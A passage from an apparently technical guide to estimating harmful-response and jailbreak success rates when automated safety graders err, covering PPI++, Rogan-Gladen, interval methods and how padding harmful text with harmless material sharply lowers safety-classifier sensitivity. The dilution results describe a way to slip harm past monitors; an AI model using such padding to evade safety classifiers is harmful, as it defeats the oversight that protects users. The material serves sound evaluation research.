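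The formula can also return impossible values. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-turn jailbreaks, writes out the flagged-rate equation for its own grader. On 279 human-labelled responses, the grader wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones (14.8%). With these error rates, the formula would correct a measured attack success rate of 20% to 13.8% and one of 60% to 66.6%. The uncertainty in the error rates alone would give the 66.6% figure a margin of 5.9 points. The formula would correct a measured rate of 90% to 106%. This grader would flag only 85% of responses even if all of them were harmful, so a much higher flagged rate suggests that the error rates don't apply to those responses.

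### PPI and its tuning weight

PPI does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. The true rate is the average verdict plus the average of (label − verdict), and people can measure the second average on the sample:

estimate = flagged rate of unlabelled responses + harmful share of sample − flagged share of sample

In the example this is 10.96% + 9.0% − 12.0%, or 8.0%. The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, provided the sample is random. Its variance is

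flagged × (1 − flagged) / unlabelled + [error rate − (flagged − true)²] / labels

The grader errs on 6.2% of the corpus, so the variance of the differences between labels and verdicts is 0.062 − 0.03², or 0.0611, and the PPI margin is 2.5 points. With labels alone, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736, and the margin is 2.7 points. PPI gives a slightly narrower margin because the differences vary slightly less than the labels.

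Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how far the grader can move the estimate:

estimate = harmful share of sample + λ × (flagged rate of unlabelled responses − flagged share of sample)

With λ = 0 this is the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = covariance of label and verdict / (variance of verdict × (1 + labelled / unlabelled))

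For yes-or-no verdicts, the covariance divided by the variance equals the harmful share of flagged responses minus the harmful share of passed ones. In the invented corpus this is 58.2% − 1.8%, or 0.56, which the factor for sample sizes lowers to 0.54. The sample has 1.04 points more flags than the rest of the corpus. PPI lowers the estimate by 1.04 points, as if every extra flag were an extra harmful response. PPI++ lowers it by only 0.54 × 1.04 = 0.56 points, to 8.4%, because an extra flag adds about half a harmful response on average.

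The variance of PPI++ with the best weight is

[true × (1 − true) / labels] × [1 − ρ² × unlabelled / (labelled + unlabelled)]

where ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts. Here ρ² is 0.42, which gives a margin of 2.0 points. For the sample in the example, evaluators would report 8.4% with an interval from 6.2% to 10.6%, in place of a flagged rate of 11.0% with an interval from 10.4% to 11.6%.

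When the grader has only two possible verdicts, PPI++ amounts to applying the stratified estimate to a random sample, which here gives 0.11 × 28/48 + 0.89 × 8/352, also 8.4%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that no well-behaved estimator using the same verdicts and a random set of labels can have a smaller variance than PPI++ in large samples.

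The stratified version also works for a third verdict such as "none", which becomes another group with its own harmful share. For a grader that returns scores, Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average human label at each score. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when human ratings did not rise linearly with the grader's scores.

### When a correction is worse than ignoring the grader

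The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for four graders on a corpus where 8% of responses are harmful and people label a random sample of 400. Human labels alone give a margin of 2.7 points in every row.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Youden's J | ρ² | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 99% | 0.89 | 0.78 | ± 1.5 | ± 1.4 | ± 1.3 |
| 80% / 95% | 0.75 | 0.42 | ± 3.2 | ± 2.5 | ± 2.0 |
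| 80% / 90% | 0.70 | 0.27 | ± 4.5 | ± 3.2 | ± 2.3 |
| 60% / 80% | 0.40 | 0.07 | ± 10.2 | ± 4.4 | ± 2.6 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than labels alone in three of the four rows because it takes only the error rates from the sample and leaves out how many of the 400 responses people found harmful. PPI uses that count but gives every grader verdict full weight, so a grader with many false alarms makes the estimate less precise than labels alone would.

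Assuming the grader has scored a very large corpus, Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than human labels alone. For the grader in the invented corpus, their condition holds for true rates between about 12.5% and 67.5%. If sensitivity equals specificity and J is below 0.71, the condition fails at every true rate. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

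A corrected rate can have a larger error than the raw flagged rate. According to Fiedler, Greiner showed this for disease tests in 2003. In the invented corpus, it would happen at a true rate of 20%, where false alarms and misses cancel out. The raw rate would then be correct apart from a small sampling error, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate would have a margin of error of 3.6 points. Evaluators can't rely on the raw rate for this reason, because they would need to know the true rate to tell that the errors cancel out.

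PPI++ avoids these losses in large samples because the values it can choose for the weight λ include 0 and 1. The best weight can't give a larger variance than either, and PPI++ can estimate that weight accurately from a large sample. When the grader is nearly useless, the weight is close to zero and the interval is close to the one from the human labels alone.

With few labels, PPI++ can be less precise than using the labels alone, because it estimates the weight from the same labels as the rate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats n labels alone only if the correlation between labels and predictions exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400.

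Rare harm is a harder case. Under the exact formula of Mani and colleagues, PPI++ needs about 40 labels to break even on the invented corpus, even though the correlation of 0.65 is far above the threshold for normal data. With 400 labels, the penalty adds less than 0.1 points to the margin.

Their formula applies to the cross-fitted version, which uses half the labels to choose the weight and the other half to estimate the rate, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Using all the labels for both steps introduces a small bias. The usual interval is then always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the real error is larger. With 20 labels from a dataset of predicted protein structures, such intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting or labels alone.

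### Why Lee and Chen recommend different estimators

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ and prove that even plain PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen when the grader is imperfect but better than chance. Each recommendation is sound under its paper's assumptions about where the labelled responses come from.

Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of responses. The harmful share of that sample is then an unbiased estimate of the harmful share of the corpus, and discarding it wastes information. They compared methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and treating a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons as labelled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The graders' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so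 the gap between methods would be much smaller for a good grader of harmful content.

Lee and colleagues consider labels collected in advance, perhaps from a set with a different share of positive cases than the set being evaluated. They assume only that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Suppose evaluators use a labelled set of 400 responses, half of them harmful, to correct the rate for the invented corpus. If the error rates are the same, Rogan-Gladen gives (0.11 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 8.0%, with a margin of 3.8 points. PPI gives 11.0% + 50.0% − 42.5%, or 18.5%, and PPI++ gives about 27% because it gives more weight to the labelled set's harmful share. Rogan-Gladen is correct here because it does not use that share, which is much higher than the corpus's.

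The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a biased estimate if the grader's error rates differ between the labelled set and the corpus. If the false positive rate were 5% in the labelled set but 10% in the corpus, the grader would flag 15.6% of the corpus, and the formula would return 14.1% instead of the true 8%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which a grader's error rates differ between two systems, so the measured attack success rate is too low for one and too high for the other. It also cites a report that two graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style and type of prompt may change a grader's behaviour, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses.

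PPI++ is the better default when the validation sample is drawn at random from the corpus. Its interval does not require the grader's error rates to be the same for every model, attack or length, because the sample contains all of them in roughly the right proportions. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the labels come from another set, but evaluators then need evidence that the error rates also apply to the corpus, since graders have behaved differently on new responses in many cases.

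### Multiplying by precision

Gao and the coin-flip audit both recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision. The product always equals the true rate multiplied by the grader's sensitivity, so it leaves out the harm the grader missed and is only a lower bound. In the invented corpus it is 6.4%, while the true rate is 8%. With 400 labelled flags, the interval would run from about 5.9% to 6.9%, which excludes the true rate because the interval doesn't account for missed harm either.

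Precision-corrected rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order. If two attacks both succeed on 20% of requests but the grader's sensitivity is 90% for one and 60% for the other, the corrected rates are 18% and 12%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged responses, so it could not check for such a difference. It also multiplies the attack success rate, which counts requests with at least one flagged response, by precision, which is measured on single responses. If a request has several flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is usually higher than the precision, so the product is too low for this reason as well.

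### Few labels and rates near zero

The usual margin formulas work badly when a count is close to zero. If people find no harmful responses among 400, the binomial formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(share + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

With no harmful responses among 400 labels, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.95%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compares many methods in simulations of 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate.

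Lee and colleagues use a similar adjustment for the Rogan-Gladen estimator. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one incorrect verdict to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, do the same for specificity, and add slightly more to the counts used to estimate the flagged rate. They also shift the centre of the interval a little. For an average sample of 400 from the invented corpus, the interval changes from 4.8%–11.2% to 4.8%–11.5%. The adjustment matters more when, for example, a sample contains four harmful responses and the grader caught all of them. The plain formula then uses a sensitivity of exactly 100%, while the adjusted one uses 5/6, or 83%.

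Corrected rates can fall below zero when harm is rare. If 1% of the corpus were harmful, the same grader would flag 5.75% of responses, barely more than its false positive rate of 5%. In about a quarter of random samples of 400, the estimated false positive rate would exceed 5.75%, so Rogan-Gladen would give a negative harmful rate. PPI would give one in about a fifth of samples. The stratified PPI++ estimate can't be negative, because it is a weighted average of shares. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero, and Chen and colleagues calculate theirs on the log-odds scale, where every value converts back to a rate between 0 and 1. Calculated that way, an estimate of 8% with the PPI++ margin given above has an interval of 6.2% to 10.3%.

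Bootstrapping is a common alternative to variance formulas. The analyst draws new samples with replacement from the data, recalculates the corrected rate each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. To include both sources of error, Fiedler resamples the labelled and unlabelled items separately. But resampling can't produce a kind of error that is absent from the original sample. About one in five random samples of 100 responses from the invented corpus would contain no harmful response that the grader missed, and neither would any bootstrap sample drawn from them.

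Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere in the simulations and advises against them for fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, includes Wilson intervals and PPI++. It shrinks the PPI++ weight when few labels are available and allows for uncertainty in the weight. Arawjo also warns against skipping correction because agreement is high. In simulated comparisons of yes-or-no scores, tests on raw verdicts could have a false-positive rate of about 37% even when kappa was 0.81.

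Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, and not worth the trouble below 0.2. The gain depends on

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / corpus size))

In the invented corpus, 400 labels combined with the grader's verdicts give about the same precision as 673 labels alone. But ρ² depends on the harmful rate as well as the grader. If only 1% of the corpus were harmful, ρ² would drop to 0.10 with the same error rates, and the 400 labels would be equivalent to about 444.

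The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition. These minimums are too low for rare harm. A random sample of 30 responses from the invented corpus contains 2.4 harmful ones on average, and 8% of such samples contain none.

There is also about a 15% chance that this grader would agree with people on all 30. PPI would then treat it as perfect and report a margin of about 0.6 points, based only on the flagged rate. Here, Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false positive and one imaginary false negative to the labelled set, and saying so in the report. This leaves the estimate unchanged but widens the margin to about 9 points, which much better reflects what 30 labels can show.

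### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

When labels are very scarce, evaluators can accept some bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use maximum likelihood to find the harmful rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make all the data most probable, including the verdicts on unlabelled responses. Without restrictions, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues restrict sensitivity and the false positive rate to plausible ranges, using 75% credible intervals from the labelled sample.

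Suppose 40 labels from the invented corpus include three harmful responses, all flagged, and 37 harmless ones, two of them flagged. The 75% ranges are then about 59% to 97% for sensitivity and 3% to 13% for the false positive rate. The grader flags 11% of the corpus, so if both ranges contain the true values, the harmful rate is at most about 14%. The Wilson interval from the 40 labels alone runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. However, the 14% is not the upper end of a 95% interval, because each 75% range will miss the true value fairly often.

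If the ranges for the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate are wrong, the estimate is biased, and adding unlabelled responses does not remove the bias. A small error in the bound on the false positive rate shifts the estimate more than an equal error in the bound on sensitivity, by a factor of (1 − true rate) / true rate. At a true harmful rate of 8%, this factor is 11.5.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader. The bounds lowered the mean squared error by about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Applying separate bounds to groups of responses with similar grader confidence lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Their theory covers bounds fixed in advance, not bounds taken from the same labels as the estimate. The method is therefore a reasonable way to stabilise a pilot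 estimate, but its guarantees are weaker than those of PPI++ with a few hundred labels.

### This corpus or future responses

An interval can describe the harmful share of the responses already collected, or the rate at which the model would respond harmfully to similar requests in future. The margins calculated so far for the estimators are for the future rate and treat the corpus as a random sample of what the model might produce.

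For the existing corpus, the flagged rate has no sampling error, because the grader has scored every response. The margin from labels alone is also multiplied by √(1 − labels / corpus size), because labelling leaves less of the corpus unknown. With 400 labels from 10,000 responses, that factor is 0.98. The margin falls from 2.7 to 2.6 points for labels alone and from 2.5 to 2.4 for PPI, and it hardly changes for PPI++.

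When people label much of a small corpus, the margin of error is much smaller for the corpus's own harmful rate than for the rate in future responses from the same model. If people label all 500 responses in a corpus and find 40 harmful, the corpus's harmful rate is exactly 8%, apart from labelling mistakes. The margin for future responses is still 2.4 percentage points, because another 500 responses would contain a different number of harmful ones.

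A claim about the model's future behavior also requires the requests to be typical of those it will receive. Fiedler notes that intervals for a benchmark apply to other questions only if the benchmark's questions represent a broader population. Correcting the grader's errors does not make the requests representative. If evaluators drew the requests at random from such a population, they can calculate an interval by resampling whole requests, as for any clustered sample, and recalculating the flagged rate, the weight λ and the corrected rate each time.

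## Long responses: more grader errors and wider intervals

Graders often make more errors on long responses, so a correction that is accurate for a whole corpus can still be wrong for part of it. Both graders and human labellers overlook a harmful passage more easily in 3,000 words than in 300. If evaluators apply the same pair of error rates to short and long responses, they can get the harmful rate of both groups wrong, and a model that merely writes more can look less safe than it is.

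### How length leads to errors

A response might contain eight lines of working malware inside a 3,000-word lecture on network security. The grader has to return one verdict for the whole text, even though nearly all of it is harmless. Researchers call this dilution, and it mostly causes graders to miss harmful content.

Harm can also depend on how the parts of a response fit together. One section may list chemicals and another the quantities, when neither is much use alone. Or a paragraph may repeat a racist claim that the next paragraph refutes. A grader that judges each part separately is likely to get both cases wrong, and one that reads everything at once still has to connect distant passages. Language models struggled with a similar task in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which compared six models with people at finding defects in documents. All six flagged broken logic less often than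 people did, because finding it requires reading the whole document. They came closer to people on false facts, which a model can check one at a time.

Some graders don't read the whole response, because the rubric, the request and the response must all fit inside the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can read at once. Some software cuts off the excess without warning. If a grader reads only the first 4,000 words of 6,000-word responses, and a harmful passage is equally likely to come anywhere, a third of those passages lie beyond the cut. A sensitivity of 92% on the text the grader reads then falls to 61% on whole responses. Other software returns an error, which leaves the response without a verdict. Comparing the length of every grader input with the limit reveals both problems.

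Longer responses also give a grader more opportunities for a false alarm. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors that score a response as the model writes it and flag it if the score crosses a threshold at any point. On one of the two datasets, both detectors made most of their false alarms in the longest fifth of the safe responses.

### Fifteen classifiers and a growing pile of padding

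The most detailed measurements of dilution come from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested 15 safety classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. It padded about 15,200 labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks with harmless Wikipedia passages, bringing each to one of eight total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The original text was at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. A classifier's verdict counted as correct if it matched the original label.

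The table shows the sensitivity of five of the classifiers, in per cent, and the average for all 15.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
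| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

Average sensitivity fell by 50 points, while average specificity rose slightly, from 86.7% to 88.0%. (The paper's text describes this 1.3-point change as a fall, but its table shows a rise.) This lowered Youden's J from 0.60 to 0.11. At the greatest length, a typical classifier passed most responses, whether harmful or not, so its verdicts carried little information.

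Classifiers with similar sensitivity on short texts could differ widely on longer ones, so agreement measured on short responses would not reveal the difference. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were within three points of each other on short texts, but at 4,096 words one caught 14% of the harmful texts and the other caught 81%.

Part of the decline comes from unreadable verdicts, which Chen, Wu and Hu counted as errors. At 32,768 words, WildGuard returned an unreadable verdict on 40% of texts and NemotronGuard V3 on 36%. An English text of that length usually comes to more than 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which exceeds the context window of about 32,000 tokens in WildGuard's base model, Mistral 7B v0.3. Evaluators can at least distinguish unreadable verdicts from wrong ones by recording them as a third verdict, "none".

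### Separating dilution from length

Padding makes a text longer and lowers its harmful share, so either change could explain the misses. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Hu built a control set that replaced the padding with copies of the harmful text, so the texts grew just as long but were entirely harmful. Average sensitivity fell by 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, whereas it fell by 51 points in the matching test with padding.

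Dilution thus seems to account for about two thirds of the loss. But the control may understate the effect of length, because each copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm. The results by share of harmful text also support dilution as an explanation. For responses, sensitivity was 83.5% when harmful text made up at least half of the words and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%.

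The probable cause is that a classifier divides a fixed amount of attention among all the words in its input when it produces its verdict, so additional text takes attention from the harmful passage. In six of the classifiers, the passage's share of attention in the longest texts was between a third and a fifth of its share in the shortest. Hiding the padding from the same models raised their sensitivity from 47.8% to 70.2% on texts of about 8,000 words or more.

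Classifiers caught harmful text in responses most often when it came at the very beginning, and they did relatively worse in the middle as length increased. The kind of padding mattered less than position. When Chen, Wu and Hu padded with real conversations, program code or Chinese text instead of English Wikipedia, sensitivity still fell by 33 to 41 points.

These experiments show that dilution can make a grader much less sensitive, but they don't measure how often this happens in real evaluations. A model that writes 3,000 words on building a weapon usually spreads the harmful material through its answer, which resembles the repeated copies more than the padding. Few responses run to 32,768 words, and at 1,024 words the average loss was 12 points. The study also tested only small, dedicated classifiers, with at most 20 billion parameters, and no frontier model with a rubric. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard,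 which applies a policy written by its user, is the closest to a prompted grader, and it lost the least sensitivity.

### Results from other long texts

General-purpose models also miss more harmful sentences in longer inputs. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, the models found fewer of them as the number of harmless sentences grew. They did better on explicit than implied abuse, and usually did best on sentences near the beginning of the list.

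Despite these errors, the share of sentences that the models flagged stayed close to the true share, because misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. When given one sentence at a time, the same models instead flagged too many. Llama 3 8B called 37% of the sentences in one dataset toxic, while people had labelled 11% that way. The lists were random collections of sentences, so they don't closely resemble a coherent response.

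Attached documents can have a similar effect. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested safety classifiers on user queries with retrieved documents added, as happens when a chatbot looks things up before answering. The documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, mostly from right to wrong. Among the Llama Guard models, Llama Guard 3 changed its verdicts least often on queries but most often on responses, so testing a grader on queries is a poor way to predict how well it will grade responses.

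The best evidence against a general length effect comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant. They used a model to lengthen answers without changing their meaning, then asked 11 graders which of two answers was safer. The longer wording changed a model's win rate by less than 2.5 points for every grader. When the two answers differed only in wording, however, several graders tended to call the longer one less safe, GPT-4 Turbo by a net 25 points.

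This result is consistent with *LongGuard*'s. Rewording lengthens the harmful and harmless parts together, so the harmful share stays about the same. Graders appear to make far fewer errors on texts lengthened this way than on texts where harmless material surrounds a short harmful passage.

The effect of length also depends on the type of task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested general-purpose graders on research reports, stories and other texts averaging 9,250 tokens. They sorted each dataset by length and tracked the accuracy of four strong graders. Accuracy generally fell with length in three of the six datasets, but not in creative writing, and it showed no steady trend in the other two.

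One case from their tests, which did not concern harm, suggests how a long response could cause a false alarm. A 12,000-token answer to a chemistry question contained a lot of background but only a few sentences on the problem itself. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. A grader that rewards coverage more than substance might likewise flag a long response full of technical background that gives an attacker nothing usable.

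### Short and long responses in the invented corpus

The invented corpus has 7,000 short responses and 3,000 long ones. The long responses are more often harmful, partly because refusals tend to be short. The grader also makes more false positives and more false negatives on long responses.

| | Short | Long | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| True harmful rate | 5% | 15% | 8% |
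| Sensitivity | 92% | 71% | 80% |
| Specificity | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Flagged rate | 7.5% | 19.2% | 11.0% |
| Harmful responses missed | 28 | about 130 | about 160 |
| Rate after correction with pooled error rates | 3.3% | 18.9% | 8.0% |

Long responses make up 30% of the corpus and contain 82% of the harm the grader missed. The last row shows the Rogan-Gladen estimate for each group, calculated with the corpus-wide sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%. The overall rate is correct only because the errors in the two groups' estimates cancel.

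The pooled correction makes the comparison between long and short responses less accurate than no correction would. Long responses are truly harmful three times as often as short ones, but the ratio is 2.6 using the raw flagged rates and 5.8 after the correction.

The usual binomial interval for the long group is 19.2% ± 1.4 points, which lies well above the true rate of 15%. If people label 100 random responses from that group, PPI++ gives an estimate centred on 15% with a margin of error of about 5.9 points. The margin would be 7.0 points with the labels alone, and 10.8 points with Rogan-Gladen using error rates from the same 100 labels.

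The corrected interval is four times as wide as the binomial one, partly because the grader's verdicts add less information about long responses. With those verdicts, 100 human labels are as informative as about 142 labels alone in the long group, compared with 216 in the short group.

Evaluators can calculate the overall rate by weighting the corrected rates for short and long responses by 70% and 30%. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 280 short and 120 long responses. The other allocation below minimises the margin of error for the overall rate.

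| Labels, short / long | Margin for short | Margin for long | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 / 120 | ± 1.8 points | ± 5.4 | ± 2.0 |
| 214 / 186 | ± 2.0 | ± 4.3 | ± 1.9 |

Taking nearly half of the labels from long responses improves the estimate for that group a lot and the overall estimate a little. This comparison assumes that every label costs the same, although long responses take longer to read.

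Evaluators should compute a separate interval for each length group if they discuss the groups separately or compare models that write at different lengths. They should set the length cut-offs before looking at the labels, so that they can't choose the ones that give the most convenient result. Two or three groups are usually enough, and splitting a sample of 400 into five would leave some groups with only a few harmful responses.

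### A wordier model can look less safe

Suppose two models each respond harmfully 8% of the time, whether the response is short or long. Model A writes long responses to 10% of requests and model B to 60%. With the error rates from the split corpus, the grader flags 10.1% of short responses and 14.9% of long ones. Overall, it flags 10.6% of model A's responses and 13.0% of model B's.

Model B looks less safe only because its responses are longer. The pooled correction widens the gap, giving 7.5% for model A and 10.6% for model B. Separate error rates for each length give 8% for both.

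The bias can also go the other way and make the wordier model look safer. With these error rates, the grader flags short and long responses equally often when 25% of each are harmful. Above that rate, which a strong attack can easily reach, the extra misses on long responses outnumber the extra false alarms. If only sensitivity fell with length, which is roughly the pattern in *LongGuard*, the wordier model would look safer at any rate of harmful responses. Evaluators therefore need labels for both short and long responses to tell the direction of the bias.

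### Grading in chunks

One remedy for dilution is to split a response into chunks, grade each one, and count the response as harmful if the grader flags any of them. A harmful passage then makes up much more of the text the grader reads at once. But each chunk adds another chance of a false positive, just as each extra response does when evaluators sample many responses to one request. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% per chunk becomes about 18% over 20 chunks. Keeping the rate for whole responses at 3% would require a rate of about 0.15% per chunk.

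Suppose each long response in the invented corpus consists of 20 chunks and each harmful one has its harm in a single chunk. If the grader catches 92% of harmful chunks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, chunking changes the results for the long group as follows:

| | Whole response | 20 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.75 |
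| Flagged rate (true rate 15%) | 19.2% | 29.5% |
| Precision | 56% | 48% |
| PPI++ margin with 100 labels | ± 5.9 points | ± 5.7 points |

Chunking finds most of the harm that the grader otherwise misses, so it is attractive for a filter that must let little through. It is less useful for measuring the rate of harmful responses, because it moves the raw rate further from the true rate and hardly narrows the corrected interval.

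Chen, Wu and Hu found the same trade-off in their padded texts. With chunks of 64 words, the average false positive rate of six classifiers was 44% on texts of 4,096 words and 75% on texts of 32,768 words. Chunks of 512 words lowered the rate on the longer texts to 35%. The rates grew much more slowly with length than they would if errors were independent. But the padding was unusually safe, because they had discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several classifiers flagged as unsafe. Ordinary harmless responses to harmful requests could well cause more false alarms.

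The full method chooses a chunk size based on each text's length and keeps any "unsafe" verdict that the classifier gave to the whole text. On new padded texts, it raised the average F1 from 65% to 82% but also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. These figures imply that sensitivity rose from roughly 53% to 84%. At these rates, the method would flag about 38% of a corpus in which 15% of responses are harmful.

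Chunking also costs more, because every chunk needs its own copy of the instructions. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports that a language model's accuracy fell on longer comments, but that splitting them would probably be too expensive when the instructions are longer than the text. The method in *LongGuard*, whose classifiers need only short instructions, processed up to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading.

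A grader can combine the scores for a response's parts instead of treating any single flag as decisive. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) first uses a parser to identify how the segments of a response relate, for example whether one explains or contradicts another. It then combines the segments' harm scores by probabilistic inference along that structure. This could distinguish a quoted racist claim from an endorsed one. Zhang and Wan report better detection on long responses across several benchmarks and classifiers, with significantly fewer false positives.

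A cheaper option is to have the grader reread each flagged chunk with the surrounding text before confirming the verdict. Overlapping the chunks also helps, because otherwise a boundary can split a harmful passage. Each of these methods amounts to a new grader, so evaluators need to estimate its errors on complete responses from the corpus. They can't calculate these from error rates for single chunks, because errors within one response tend to occur together.

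### Human labels for long responses

People miss passages too, but the corrections described earlier all assume that human labels are correct. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) asked annotators to judge from a model's long written reasoning whether the model was aligned. One group studied labelled examples first, yet its average F1 was only 0.52. Agreement within the group was 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. A group without the examples did better. Annotators described the work as taxing. Predicting a model's behaviour from its reasoning is harder than recognising harmful instructions, so people probably do better at ordinary labelling than these figures suggest.

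Fatigue may add to the problem. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators tended to give longer runs of identical labels as the work went on, and their agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. They were labelling sentiment, but someone reading many 3,000-word responses could easily start repeating labels too.

If labellers overlooked the harm in 20% of the 450 harmful long responses, the reference labels would put the harmful rate of the long group at 12% instead of 15%, and PPI++ would also estimate 12%. The grader's measured sensitivity would depend on whether it missed the same responses as the labellers. If the labellers' misses were unrelated to the grader's, its measured sensitivity would stay at 71%, but about 64 of its correct flags would count as false alarms. If the grader had also missed all 90 responses that the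 labellers missed, its measured sensitivity would be 89%.

Majority voting handles oversights poorly, because two readers who missed a passage outvote the one who found it. If each of three readers independently overlooks 20% of harmful passages, the majority misses 10%. A better method is to have two readers mark any passage that might be harmful and send every marked passage to an adjudicator. The two readers would both overlook only 4% of harmful passages. The marks also let the adjudicator decide quickly and show where in a response the grader misses harmful content.

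Labellers can work through a long response section by section, provided they give the final label to the whole response. Mixing long and short responses in each session helps keep fatigue from affecting mainly the long ones.

### Estimating a length effect by regression

Splitting responses into short and long is convenient but crude, because errors may increase gradually with length. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, instead fits one regression to ratings from both people and automated graders. The regression predicts each rating from who gave it, which model wrote the response and, where relevant, how long the response was. It therefore estimates the harmful rate and the grader's biases together, along with their joint uncertainty.

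In their example on length, raters choose the better of two answers. The log-odds of choosing the first answer, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it, are

baseline + effect of the pair of models + effect of the rater + rater's length slope × difference in length

A positive slope means that the rater favours longer answers. In the regression, the human and the automated grader have separate slopes drawn from a common distribution, which steadies the estimates when data are scarce. Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each effect. To test for a length bias, they compare how well the regression predicts held-out data with and without the length term.

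They note that the same approach works for ratings of single responses. For harmful verdicts, the regression could be

log-odds of "harmful" = baseline + effect of the model + effect of the rater + a × length + b × length, for the automated grader only

where a describes how the human labels change with length and b describes how far the grader departs from that pattern. But b can be close to zero even when length greatly increases the grader's errors. From short to long responses in the invented corpus, the log-odds rise by 1.21 for the human labels and by 1.08 for the grader. The difference is only −0.13, because the extra misses nearly offset the extra false alarms.

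To find the errors themselves, evaluators can predict the grader's verdict from the human label:

log-odds of a flag = a + b × label + c × length + d × label × length

Here label is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones, c is the effect of length on the grader's verdicts for harmless responses, and c + d is the effect for harmful ones. Length is coded as 0 for short and 1 for long. In the invented corpus, c is 1.28 because the false positive rate rises from 3% for short responses to 10% for long ones, and c + d is −1.55 because sensitivity falls from 92% to 71%.

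When actual word counts are available, the logarithm of length is a sensible measure to use. In *LongGuard*, the average log-odds of catching a harmful text fell roughly linearly, by about 0.3 with each doubling of length. But a straight line would fit some graders badly. WildGuard's sensitivity, for example, fell from 76% to 14% between 1,024 and 4,096 words. Plotting the errors by length group is a simple way to check whether a straight line fits.

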